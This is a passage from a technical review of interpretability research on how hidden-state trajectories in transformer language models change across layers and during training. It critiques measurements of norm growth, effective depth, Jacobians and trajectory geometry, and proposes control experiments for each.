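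The output limits this count as well. If only two next tokens are plausible, their probabilities can shift in only one way, so the count would be 1 even if the layers preserved every direction. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what the layers do than the products of Jacobians are.

Of the four claims, only the loss of directions has direct support from several model families. Fernando and Guitchounts found it in models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and Google. The public code of OLMo 3 normalizes sublayer outputs, as OLMo 2 does, so the pattern does not depend on pre-norm. They also cite a 2025 study by Golden that used a different linear approximation and found a stronger loss in Llama 3.2 3B. The evidence concerns the network as a whole, and the comparison across families still rests on layers that processed one token at a time.

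## How the patterns appear during training

An untrained copy of OLMo 3 loses far fewer directions over its layers than the trained model does, so training must cause much of that loss. Other patterns may need no training. A transformer with random weights also adds an update at every layer, and this alone makes the norm grow and neighboring layers resemble each other. Researchers can measure random-weight models to find what the architecture produces by itself, then measure checkpoints to find when training changes it.

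### What to expect before training

Developers initialize the layers independently and at similar scales, so the updates should be about equally long and nearly orthogonal to the state they are added to. These are the two conditions for the square-root law, so an untrained model's norm should grow with depth, but not exponentially. The long stretch of exponential growth in GPT2-XL must therefore come from training.

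The same assumptions predict the turning angles. If a 32-layer model of width 4,096 with output normalization, like OLMo 3 7B, starts with weights and embeddings that have a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, the embedding has a norm of 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28. Each sublayer adds a vector of length 64, so each layer adds a vector of length about 64√2, or 90.5. The first layer turns the state by arctan(90.5 / 1.28), and each later layer l turns it by arctan(1 / √(l − 1)).

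| Layer | Expected turn | Expected norm after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 degrees | 91 |
| 2 | 45 degrees | 128 |
| 8 | 21 degrees | 256 |
| 16 | 14 degrees | 362 |
| 32 | 10 degrees | 512 |

In a model like this, the turn of nearly 90 degrees at the first layer is present before training because the random updates are much longer than the embedding. In a pre-norm model, the size of the first turn depends on the ratio of initial update length to embedding length, and this ratio varies between recipes.

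At initialization, the large turn at the last layer should be absent. The expected turns shrink with each layer through the last, so the jump rate, which counts increases in turning, should be zero there. The final normalization should also hardly turn the state, because its learned scale usually starts at 1 for every coordinate. These predictions come from calculations, and none of the studies discussed below reports turning angles at initialization.

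The first token's very long state also seems to be learned. Gahtan and colleagues tested a randomly initialized Gemma-3-4B and found that the first token's norm ratio was 1.00 with each of three seeds, and 1.20 without output normalization. Both values are far below the ratios of tens or hundreds in some trained models. A likely reason for the 1.20 is that the first token can attend only to itself, while untrained heads at later positions average many unrelated vectors, which makes the result shorter. Output normalization removes that difference.

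LayerNorm produces another pattern before any training. It subtracts the mean, so its output cannot vary along one direction, which can be calculated from the learned scale. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) checked this in 14 language and image models in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*. With random weights, the predicted direction matched the measured one to four decimal places in all nine LayerNorm models, and the five RMSNorm models had no such direction. In the trained Pythia models, the states varied even less along other directions, so someone who examined only the trained models could easily attribute all of these directions to learning, including the one LayerNorm causes.

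### Effective depth with random and trained weights

Effective depth, which summarizes how similar the states of different layers are, is about the same in trained models as in models with random weights. Gahtan and colleagues compared both versions of nine models and found that effective depth divided by the number of layers differed by at most 0.018 between the two versions of any model. They conclude that architecture and initialization largely determine the order of magnitude of effective depth.

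The division makes the effect of training look smaller than it is. The largest difference was in Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers. Its effective depth fell from about 1.51 with random weights to 1.08 after training. That drop is almost half of the range between 1, the lowest possible value, and 1.92, the value that uncorrelated updates would give.

The effect is easier to see in the gap, the percentage by which effective depth falls short of the value for uncorrelated updates. The table gives the gap for the nine models and for Gemma-3-4B. The random-weight gaps, except Gemma's, are calculated from the published effective depths.

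| Model | Random weights | Trained | Trained, tokens normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 37% | 40% | 40% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 40% | 41% | 41% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 24% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44% | 2% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 21% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23% | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 31% | 44% |

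Training hardly changes the gap in OLMo 2, lowers it by 19 points in Llama, and raises it by 14 to 23 points in the four smaller Qwen3.5 models. Most of the change in Llama comes from a few token states with very large norms, since normalizing the token states brings the gap back to 41%, close to its value with random weights. Untrained models probably don't need this correction, since normalizing left the gap at 44% in Gemma-3-4B with random weights.

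With tokens normalized, all the trained OLMo 2, Llama and Qwen3.5 models have gaps between 40 and 45%. OLMo 2 and Llama already have gaps of about this size before training, whereas training raises the gap to this level in Qwen3.5. So two trained models can have the same effective depth for different reasons.

CKA, the similarity measure behind effective depth, rates the updates of unrelated random layers as similar. This is because a large random matrix roughly preserves the dot products between its inputs, up to a common factor. If two texts are close together in the residual stream, their updates are therefore close together at every layer. The updates of different layers point in unrelated directions, but CKA doesn't register this difference because it ignores rotation.

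Another result from randomly initialized models supports the role of the architecture. In the small transformers trained on Shakespeare, models with much weaker residual connections (γ of 0.5 or less) had a higher effective depth from initialization onward, with every seed. Those models later failed to learn, but that failure cannot explain the difference, which existed before training.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Gahtan and colleagues used the Hugging Face library's default initialization, which may differ from what each model's developers used. Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. For OLMo-2-7B, the paper gives effective depth per layer as 0.0357 in one place and 0.0369 in another. The random-weight average, 0.0361, lies between them, so it is unclear whether training raised or lowered this model's effective depth.

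Instruction tuning changes effective depth very little. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3.5 models differed by at most 0.002 per layer.

### Effective depth at checkpoints

Gahtan and colleagues also measured the gap during training. In OLMo-2-1B it was already about 40% at the first available checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens. It stayed between 40 and 41% in OLMo-2-7B from 412 billion to 3.5 trillion tokens, and between 40 and 43% in OLMo-2-13B from initialization to 5 trillion tokens. But in Pythia-1.4B it fell steadily, from about 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion.

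The first token could explain this contrast too. In the finished Pythia-1.4B, normalizing the tokens raises the gap from 26% to 42%. If the first token's norm grew gradually during training, the gap without normalization would fall even if all other tokens kept the same geometry. In OLMo 2, where the first token's norm never becomes very large, the gap would stay steady. Gahtan and colleagues do not attribute the contrast to any one design choice, and they do not report the token-normalized gaps at intermediate checkpoints that would show whether the first token explains it.

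The evidence on timing is also uneven. The researchers measured 25 of the 35 planned checkpoints because some OLMo 2 checkpoints were unavailable or failed. The 7B series begins only after 412 billion tokens, more than Pythia's whole training run. The researchers measured only one size of Pythia and included no Pythia model in the random-weight comparison, so this work does not establish Pythia's gap before training.

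### Jacobians in OLMo 3

Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobians of OLMo 3 7B at steps 0, 471,000 and about 1.41 million, the last pretraining step. The table gives the average symmetry of the layers, where 1 means fully symmetric.

| Layers | Step 0 | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 6 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 21 to 32 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

At step 0, the first layer is at chance level (0.016). This lowers the average of the early group, whose other four layers average about 0.79. The untrained network is therefore nearly symmetric from about the sixth layer on.

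The growing norm can account for this profile. In the calculation above, the first update is about 70 times as long as the embedding, so a small change to the embedding causes a much larger change in the update. This random response far outweighs the contribution of the identity path. At a later layer l, the response is only about 1/√(l − 1) times the size of the perturbation, or 0.18 at the last layer. The identity path dominates there, which makes the Jacobian nearly symmetric without any learning.

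Training makes the middle layers much less symmetric and the late layers only slightly less so. Symmetry therefore increases with depth partly because of the architecture. The first layer becomes more symmetric during training, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early layers as moving away from symmetry. The lowest value in the trained model is 0.281, in the second layer, so the first layer's value must be at least that high. The first layer may become more symmetric because the embeddings grow during training, so the first update is no longer much larger than they are.

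Most of the loss of directions across the whole network happens during training. Effective rank is about 326 at step 0, six to eight times the two published values for the trained model (56 and 42). The paper calls the fall two orders of magnitude, but a fall that large appears only when comparing the whole trained network with the last layer of the untrained one, whose effective rank is about 4,006.

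The effective rank over the whole network may have fallen more than eightfold, because the calculation used at most 512 singular values and so could understate the untrained network's effective rank.

Removing the non-normal part of the Jacobians greatly raised the trained model's effective rank but hardly changed the untrained model's. Training therefore creates the structure that concentrates perturbations into few directions. It also creates the weak alignment between adjacent layers, which is exactly at chance level at step 0, appears in the middle layers by step 471,000, and is stronger at the end of training.

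Fernando and Guitchounts sorted the coordinates of the residual stream into groups whose values rise and fall together across texts, then tested whether each layer stretches perturbations more along coordinates linked to several groups. None of the 32 layers did so at step 0, 14 did at step 471,000, and 24 did at the end of training. The layers therefore kept changing in the last two-thirds of training. The study follows a single model, and with only one checkpoint between the beginning and the end, we can't tell when the changes began.

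### The last-layer jump grows throughout training

For the last layer, Shibata and colleagues measured the jump rate at five points in the training of two Pythia and two original OLMo models:

| Share of training completed | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 6.06 | 4.94 |
| 40% | 2.79 | 2.23 | 7.84 | 6.40 |
| 60% | 5.37 | 4.55 | 8.84 | 7.63 |
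| 80% | 10.4 | 9.11 | 10.3 | 9.14 |
| 100% | 11.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 10.3 |

The rate rises at every step in all four models. The minimum last-layer turn implied by these rates grows from 12 to 39 degrees in Pythia-1B and from 28 to 40 degrees in OLMo-1B. The final normalization in the original OLMo can hardly turn the state, so the growth there must come almost entirely from the layer itself.

The two sizes of each family follow similar curves, although Pythia-12B is twelve times as large as Pythia-1B. Pythia's rate roughly doubles between 60 and 80% of training and then nearly levels off, while OLMo's is already about half its final value at 20% and rises fairly evenly. The measurements start at 20%, so it is unknown how much of the jump OLMo has before then.

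Shibata and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of weight updates. They compared the two 170M models mentioned earlier, which were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The jump rate was 1.93 after 20,000 updates and 7.24 after 200,000, which correspond to last-layer turns of at least 16 and 31 degrees. To keep the amount of text the same, they had to cut the batch size from about 5 million tokens per update to about 500,000. Smaller batches make each update noisier, so the experiment alone cannot show that the number of updates is responsible.

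Across checkpoints from a single training run, the jump grows as the number of updates and the amount of text increase, while the batch size stays roughly fixed. The only change the two comparisons share is the increase in updates.

But across model families, the number of updates does not determine the jump. Pythia-1B had a rate of 11.2 after 143,000 updates and 300 billion tokens. OLMo-1B's rate was only about half as high, at 6.06, after slightly more updates (150,000) and more text (about 400 billion tokens).

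The final rates of the four models are close, between 10.0 and 11.9, although OLMo was trained on seven to eight times as much text. This suggests that how far a model is through its training schedule matters. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, as training proceeds, and the jump might grow as the learning rate falls. Shibata and colleagues did not test this. Ending one run at several different points, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each, would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the number of updates.

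### Geometry along the text

Other checkpoint studies measure curvature across successive tokens, not across layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work. At a fixed layer, let z_k be the state of the k-th token and v_k = z_(k+1) − z_k the difference between neighboring states. Curvature is the average angle between v_k and v_(k+1) over the text.

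Curvature across tokens can stay constant while trajectories over depth turn a great deal. If a layer rotates the states of all tokens together by 30 degrees, every turning angle is 30 degrees, but the angles between successive token differences don't change. A change in curvature during training is therefore not evidence about turning angles.

Skean and colleagues also measure prompt entropy, which is high when the tokens of a text spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. They report that measures of this kind dip markedly in the middle layers of text-generating models, but change less from layer to layer in models such as BERT, which read text in both directions.

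*Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked entropy and curvature in Pythia-1B at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000, using 1,000 sentences at each. At first the layers were much alike. After about step 4,000, or 8 billion tokens, layers 4 to 15 settled at lower entropy and curvature than the other layers. The spread between layers (the interquartile range) rose from 0.31 to 0.81 for entropy and from 0.015 to 0.060 radians for curvature.

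Layers 4 to 15 predicted brain activity in people reading the same sentences better than the other layers did. The researchers sorted the layers with an algorithm set to find exactly two groups. The groups stayed nearly the same when the researchers left out checkpoints, but this does not show that the layers naturally form two groups.

The first token may explain much of the pattern. To illustrate this, we can compare two versions of an eight-token sentence whose states point in unrelated directions. All the states have equal norms in the first version. In the second, the first token's state has a norm 35 times that of the others, the largest ratio that Gahtan and colleagues found in Pythia-1B.

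| | Equal norms | First token 35 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.08 | 0.05 |
| Curvature | 120 degrees | 115 degrees |

A single token with a long state removes nearly all the entropy. It also lowers the curvature by about 5 degrees. The first difference points almost entirely along the long state, which reduces the angle between it and the next difference from 120 to 91 degrees. In the trained model, the spread in curvature between layers is only about 3.4 degrees (0.060 radians), so an effect of this size could produce that spread.

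If this explanation is right, the study by Liu, Ma and colleagues indirectly shows when the first token begins to follow a separate path. The large decline in entropy began after about 1,000 steps, and the two groups of layers were distinct after about 4,000, which is less than 3% of training. Repeating the measurement without the first token would test the idea. An early start would be consistent with the slow fall in Pythia-1.4B's effective-depth gap, since the norm could start growing early and keep growing for a long time.

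A third measure concerns differences between texts. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, recorded the last token's state for many texts and computed the effective rank of the variation among them. In OLMo 2 and Pythia models, this rank went through three phases:

- While the learning rate was still increasing at the start of training, the rank collapsed.
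- It then expanded two- to threefold, as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text.
- Finally it declined, while accuracy on factual questions continued to improve.

The main results concern the last layer, but the phases also appeared at intermediate layers and in smaller Pythia models. The sequence has therefore been found in two model families that place normalization differently. It may continue beyond these phases, since OLMo-2-7B seemed to begin another expansion and decline late in training.

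States can have a lower effective rank without containing less useful information. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variation from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten directions reduced accuracy to 15.5%. Effective rank gives the most weight to the directions with the most variation, but the top ten contributed little to accuracy on this task.

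The rank of variation among texts depends on how much the states of real texts differ, while the rank of the Jacobian depends on how strongly the network stretches small changes. In OLMo models, the rank of variation among texts falls, rises and falls again during pretraining. The Jacobian's rank is lower at the end than at the beginning, but it need not follow a similar course in between.

### Differences between random seeds

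Random seeds barely affect the effective depth of untrained models. Gahtan and colleagues initialized seven architectures five times each, and the standard deviation of effective depth per layer was at most 0.0002. Training from different seeds can produce larger differences, but the evidence comes from small models. In the briefly trained 270M Gemma models, the effective-depth gap had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across three seeds. The Shakespeare models with ordinary residual connections had effective depths between about 1.12 and 1.14 across three seeds.

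The first token's norm can vary more. In the same Gemma models, the standard deviation of the first-token ratio was 0.04 with the standard design and 1.17, about a fifth of the average, without output normalization. So the first-token ratio in one training run may poorly predict the ratio in another run of the same model, at least early in training.

Shibata and colleagues trained 170M models with ten seeds but reported only the models' test scores, so their work does not show how much the jump rate varies between seeds. The PolyPythias, small Pythia models trained repeatedly from different seeds, would suit this comparison because their intermediate checkpoints are public. Researchers could also use them to test whether trajectory patterns behave like the attention heads Trott studied, which emerged at a consistent time but in different layers.

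### The patterns before, during and after training

The checkpoint studies discussed here give little information about when three of the main patterns appear. None reports how the norm's growth over depth changes during training, and none tracks the first token's norm directly. Shibata and colleagues plot the displacement of every layer of Pythia and OLMo from 20% of training onward, but they give numbers only for the last layer. In the table, "calculated" marks values derived from the assumptions about random weights rather than measured in these studies.

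| Pattern | At initialization | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing norm | square-root growth (calculated) | no figures | growth in every model measured, exponential in some |
| Turn at the first layer | about 89 degrees with output normalization (calculated) | no figures | close to 90 degrees in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT |
| Turns in the middle layers | shrinking with depth, from 45 to about 10 degrees over 32 layers (calculated) | no figures | about 26 degrees in Pythia-410M |
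| Last-layer jump rate | 0 (calculated) | 1.0 to 1.1 in Pythia and 4.9 to 6.1 in OLMo, at 20% | 10.0 to 11.9 in both families |
| First-token norm ratio | 1.00 in Gemma-3-4B | possibly rising after 1,000 to 4,000 steps in Pythia-1B (indirect evidence) | 1.5 to 310, depending on the model |
| Effective-depth gap, OLMo 2 | 37 to 41% | about 40% | 40 to 41% |
| Effective-depth gap, Pythia-1.4B | no figure | 44% | 26% |
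| Symmetry of middle-layer Jacobians, OLMo 3 | 0.95 | no figure | 0.65 |
| Effective rank over all layers, OLMo 3 | about 326 | no figure | 42 or 56 |

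## Findings that rest on one model or one family

Checkpoint studies cover few models because few developers publish checkpoints. Finished weights are much easier to get, but several claims about trajectories still come from one model or one family. Some of these claims also depend on a weak control or on how the researchers averaged the states, and testing more models would not solve either problem.

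### Speed and information in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the states of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 short passages from WikiText-2. They kept only the last token of each passage and took its state before every attention and feed-forward sublayer, which gives 64 states per passage with 4,096 coordinates each. They mention similar preliminary results for Gemma 2 but show no data.

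The raw step length is fairly constant in the early layers and rises most steeply in the last third of the network. Feed-forward sublayers produce longer steps than attention sublayers. The cosine between successive states also rises with depth, so the state turns less per step even as the steps get longer. GPT2-XL provides some indirect support for the increase in step length, since its sublayer outputs also get longer with depth.

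Individual coordinates change gradually. Across passages, a coordinate's values at successive sublayers have a correlation above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and the correlation rises with depth. The residual connection alone could produce this continuity, because uncorrelated updates of equal size would have the same effect. By the √(i/j) rule given earlier, they would give a correlation between successive values of 0.82 after two updates and 0.95 after ten.

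Fernando and Guitchounts also report that the mutual information between successive values of a coordinate falls sharply in the early layers. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, including through nonlinear relationships. For normally distributed variables with correlation r, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), so it should rise from 0.51 to 1.16 as r rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The researchers suggest that linear relationships replace nonlinear ones.

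Their formula offers a simpler explanation:

I = Σ p(x, y) ln( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Here p is a continuous probability density, so each term should include the area of a small cell around the point (x, y), but the printed formula leaves it out. If both variables double, their relationship stays the same, but p(x, y) falls to a quarter at corresponding points, and so does the sum. Unless the code includes the area, the result will fall whenever the coordinates get larger, as they do with depth in Llama.

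### A fair control for the rotations

Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate's slope over depth against its value and added up the path's changes in direction. The average coordinate made 10.74 rotations over the 64 states, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They interpret the rotations as a sign of unstable periodic orbits, meaning loops that nearby paths tend to leave.

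Shuffling is not a fair control because it destroys all continuity between layers. In a plot of value against slope, points above the horizontal axis move right because their value is rising, and points below it move left. Any value that repeatedly rises and falls will therefore produce clockwise loops, even if its movements are random. Shuffling pairs of values and slopes breaks the link between slope and direction of movement. The near-zero result suggests that the researchers shuffled the pairs, because shuffling the values and then recalculating the slopes would have produced clockwise loops again.

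A random walk is a stronger control. Suppose a coordinate changes by an independent, normally distributed amount at every sublayer, with the same typical size throughout, and the slope is the average of the steps before and after each state. The path's direction then changes by an average of 1/(4√2), or about 0.18, of a full rotation at each point. A path through 64 states has 62 such changes, so the expected total is

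62 / (4√2) ≈ 11.0

This is almost exactly the number measured in Llama. The steps in Llama are not all the same size, so the close match may be partly a coincidence. Even so, the rotation count is not evidence that the coordinates follow orbits.

Researchers could make the control more realistic by keeping each coordinate's actual updates, flipping their signs at random, rebuilding the states and recalculating the slopes. This would preserve the growth in step size as well as the continuity. Fernando and Guitchounts later found that most Jacobian eigenvalues are complex in three models. Those eigenvalues describe how a layer transforms small perturbations, not how a coordinate changes over depth, so their finding is not a replication.

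### Paths that return after a disturbance

To test whether trajectories correct themselves after a disturbance, Fernando and Guitchounts found the two directions in which the states of all layers vary most. For one prompt, they replaced the state at a chosen layer with points from a grid in the plane of these directions, then followed the path over the next 12 sublayers. Paths disturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned closest to the original path, while those disturbed at layers 0 and 31 often ended far from it. These results fit attractor-like behavior in the middle layers better than in the lower layers, where the paper's abstract places it.

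The poor recovery at the two ends may come from the method. Layer numbering starts at 0, so a path disturbed at layer 31 has only one layer left in which to recover. At layer 0, the problem may be scale. States are much longer in late layers, so those layers largely determine the plane. If the grid covered the same range at every layer, its points could lie very far from any ordinary state at layer 0.

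The replacement also removes every part of the state outside the plane, so a return within the plane does not show that the model recovered the lost information. To measure active correction, one could add the original run's updates to the displaced state, which gives the endpoint expected if the layers did not respond to the displacement. The test would show that the layers correct the disturbance only if the displaced run ended closer to the original than this baseline.

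### The rotate-and-stretch rule

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, tested their main claim in more models. They cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into passages of 50 tokens and followed the last token of each through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. The paths formed a bundle around a common average. To predict a state at a later layer, they used the following rule:

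1. Find the directions along which the states vary most at the current layer, and express the state in terms of them.
2. Stretch or shrink each component by the ratio between the spread of the states at the later layer and the spread at the current one.
3. Assign the results, in the same order, to the later layer's main directions.

The prediction errors were roughly normally distributed, and their variance grew exponentially with depth. Sarfati and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.2. This replicates the result across several families, though all five models share a similar pre-norm design. All five deviated from the pattern in the first few layers, and Mistral and both Llama 3.2 models also deviated at the last layer. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning caused the last-layer deviation, but Pythia models also have a large last-layer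 turn without fine-tuning. The final normalization, which is included in the recorded states, could also contribute.

The error grows by about 9% per layer in GPT-2 medium and 14% in Llama 2 7B. (These rates come from the exponents. The published multiplier for Llama's variance is −5.4, which must be a logarithm because a variance cannot be negative.) The size of the error depends on which layer is being predicted, but not on how many layers ahead it is. If each layer added fresh noise to an otherwise accurate rule, predictions further ahead would be less accurate.

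The third step of the rule may be responsible. Many directions have almost the same spread, so their order can easily change from one layer to the next. When it does, the rule matches the wrong directions and makes an error about as large as the spread, even over a single layer. If this is the cause, the exponential growth of the error would mostly reflect the growing norm.

Other results in the paper come only from GPT-2 medium. When the researchers kept only the 256 main directions after each layer, the predicted probabilities for the next token stayed fairly close to the original. The difference was about 10% of the difference between unrelated passages. They conclude that the paths occupy a curved surface with about 256 dimensions. Because they tested only one model, we can't tell whether this number would stay at 256 in a wider model or grow to remain a quarter of the width.

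Sarfati and colleagues also ran GPT-2 on random tokens, whose paths formed a nearby but separate bundle. With random weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the error law no longer held. When they reinitialized only layers 13 to 24, the states stayed close to their positions after layer 12. This fits the account of norm growth, because new layers add short updates that barely move a long state. A later conference abstract, *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, describes an analysis of such paths in various models but gives no measurements.

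### Averaged paths in Pythia

In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) tested several assumptions behind the rotate-and-stretch rule in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. He grouped text positions by the token that follows them and averaged the states in each group. In "he walked the dog" and "she fed her dog", for example, the path for "dog" is the average of the states at "the" and "her". Running Pythia-160M on 25,000 Wikipedia articles gave 25,268 such paths.

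Quemy then projected the states onto 16 directions and fitted an affine rule and a quadratic rule to each layer's steps. The affine rule multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant, and the quadratic rule also uses products of pairs of coordinates. On held-out tokens, the quadratic rule was better at every layer of both models. In the median layer, it explained 83% of the variation in the steps in both models, while the affine rule explained 69% in Pythia-160M and 76% in Pythia-410M.

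Most of this advantage comes from the projection, which can make a linear layer look nonlinear when the states lie along a curve. Suppose a state has two coordinates, x and y, and a linear layer replaces x with x + y. If the states lie along the curve y = x² and a researcher can see only x, the layer appears to replace x with x + x², which is quadratic. If y is instead normally distributed and independent of x, the best prediction of the new x from the old one is linear.

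Quemy replaced each real step in Pythia-160M with one generated by an affine rule at full width. In 16 dimensions, a quadratic rule still outperformed an affine one at all 12 layers, with almost 90% of the margin it had on the real steps. When he also replaced the states with normally distributed points that had the same mean and covariance, the quadratic rule did not outperform the affine one at any layer.

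At the full width of 768, the median non-affine share across layers was about 3% for the averaged step and 17% for the step of an individual state. Averaging can hide a nonlinear effect that depends on context. If a layer adds 1 in half of all contexts and subtracts 1 in the others, the effect on an average of 100 occurrences is typically about 0.1. Sarfati and colleagues' rule describes individual passages, so the 17% is more relevant for judging it.

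Quemy also found that part of the deviation from his rule is a lasting property of each token rather than new noise at every layer. When he simulated paths by drawing a new random error at each step, the simulated tokens had only about half of the real spread in the middle of the network. When each simulated token instead used the sequence of errors from one real token, the spread was between 93 and 119% of the real one up to the last layer.

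### How linear are the layers?

The evidence for nearly linear layers extends to other families, but its strength depends on whether the map is used to predict the next state or the step to it. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) studied seven Qwen2.5 and Llama models and fitted a single linear map to all the layers for each of 57 exam subjects. The map explained about 99% of the next state in the interior of the network, but did much worse at the first layers and somewhat worse at the last one.

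Much of this success comes from the similarity between neighboring states. In Qwen2.5-3B, predicting no change gave an average error of 24.5% of the state's length, and the linear map reduced it to 19.0%. The map therefore explained roughly 40% of the squared length of the step, since 1 − (0.190/0.245)² is 0.40. In Quemy's experiment, the affine rule explained 45 to 92% of the variation in individual steps at full width, but he fitted a separate rule for each layer.

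These results are compatible because a layer can be almost linear as a map from one state to the next while a considerable part of what it adds to the state is nonlinear.

### Which tokens keep their rank

Quemy ranked the tokens at each layer by the cosine between each token's average state and the average direction of all tokens. In Pythia-160M, the correlation between the ranks at the first and last states was 0.76. The cosine also remained stable for each token in Pythia-410M and on the Pile, Pythia's training text.

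A pattern found at one model size may not hold at another. The correlation between norm ranks in the first and last states was −0.17 in Pythia-160M but +0.47 in Pythia-410M. For a measure of how evenly a state's length is spread over its coordinates, the correlation was −0.59 in the smaller model and +0.59 in the larger one.

Token frequency may explain part of the stable cosine ranks. If every state had a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated, context-dependent part of length 3, the cosine between a token's average state and the shared direction would be about 0.60 after five occurrences and above 0.99 after 1,000. Rare tokens would then rank low at every layer even if the layers preserved nothing else about them. The same effect should preserve the norm ranks, because averages over fewer occurrences are longer. The norm ranks were not preserved in Pythia-160M, so frequency is probably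 not the whole explanation.

Quemy also tested whether tokens move towards regions where there are many other tokens. In Pythia-160M, 48% of tokens moved towards higher density, about the same as when he paired each step with another token's surroundings. Pythia-410M showed no such tendency either. This is evidence against describing the trajectories as a flow into crowded regions, at least for averaged states in Pythia.

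### Four claims from three small models

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, do describe the states as converging towards attractors. They used 150 short prompts with GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and averaged the states over each prompt. They report four results in all three models:

- Prompts about related things, such as animals, group together in the middle and late layers.
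- Successive updates differ more in direction for reasoning prompts (41 to 48 degrees) than for small changes in wording (15 to 18 degrees).
- The states of an ambiguous word such as "bank" move apart when its contexts differ.
- States change direction quickly at first, then more slowly, and slightly faster again near the end.

The paper reports replication across several families of similar design, but its plot for ambiguous words may contain placeholder values. The caption refers to "mock data" and gives a 6.5-fold separation, while the text gives 5.6-fold for GPT-2 and distances of 0.11 and 0.67, which imply about 6.1-fold. Someone needs to repeat at least this result before it can count as evidence.

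The convergence measure also cannot show convergence by itself, because it can rise when the prompts in a category get no closer together on average. It subtracts the average distance within a category from the average distance to other prompts. If the distance within the category stays at 0.5 while the distance to other prompts rises from 0.5 to 1, the measure rises from 0 to 0.5.

The angles between updates are surprisingly small, given that Aubry and colleagues' straightness measure implies an average of almost 89 degrees in trained models. Averaging over tokens can reduce such angles, and the first token can dominate an average over a prompt of only 5 to 15 tokens. If reasoning prompts are longer, length could partly explain the difference between prompt types. Pandey and colleagues compared their results with those from random weights and shuffled layers, but neither control rules this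 out.

The fourth result agrees best with other work, because Liu and colleagues also found large turns at the ends of the network and smaller ones between them. However, the three phases are defined to have boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth, so it is not a finding that the boundaries match across models.

### What a close study can establish

A broad survey can miss much of what researchers find by studying one model closely, because a survey of 30 models usually relies on one or two numbers per layer. If Quemy had only repeated the 16-dimensional comparison in many models, the quadratic rule might have won in all of them, and the result would have looked well replicated. He discovered the effect of the projection by building artificial paths and fitting individual states at full width, which is practical in a small model.

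One model is also enough to disprove a general claim or show that something is possible. In Pythia-160M, for example, averaged steps are nearly affine while individual steps are much less so. Finding out how common this is requires a survey of more models, but it makes sense to check the measurement in one model before repeating it in others.

The table lists the level of replication for each finding and the easiest test that could raise it, starting with a better control where the original one is weak. The first test for the claims about rotations and mutual information does not need a second model.

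| Finding | Replication so far | Later evidence | Cheapest useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speed rises most in the last third | one model | indirect, from norm growth | measure step lengths in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 |
| Mutual information falls early | one model | none known | give every coordinate the same variance and recalculate, then add Pythia |
| About 10.7 rotations per coordinate | one model | none known; a random walk gives about 11 | flip the signs of the updates, then add Pythia |
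| Paths return after a disturbance | one model, one prompt | indirect, from Jacobians | compare with unchanged updates on many prompts, then add Qwen2.5 |
| Rotate-and-stretch rule | several families of similar design | partial tests of linearity in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama | apply the rule to OLMo 2, with "no change" as a baseline |
| About 256 dimensions are enough | one model | none known | repeat in Llama 3.2 1B, which has twice the width |
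| Quadratic rule wins in 16 dimensions | two sizes of one family | none known; mostly an effect of projection | repeat with the artificial affine paths in GPT-2 small |
| Averaged steps are nearly affine, individual steps less so | one model | none known | repeat at full width in GPT-2 small |
| Tokens keep their angular rank | two sizes of one family | none known | use equal numbers of occurrences per token, then add GPT-2 small |
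| Four claims about prompt geometry | three families reported, but with doubtful data | partial support for the three phases | rerun the public code with prompts of equal length and without the first token |
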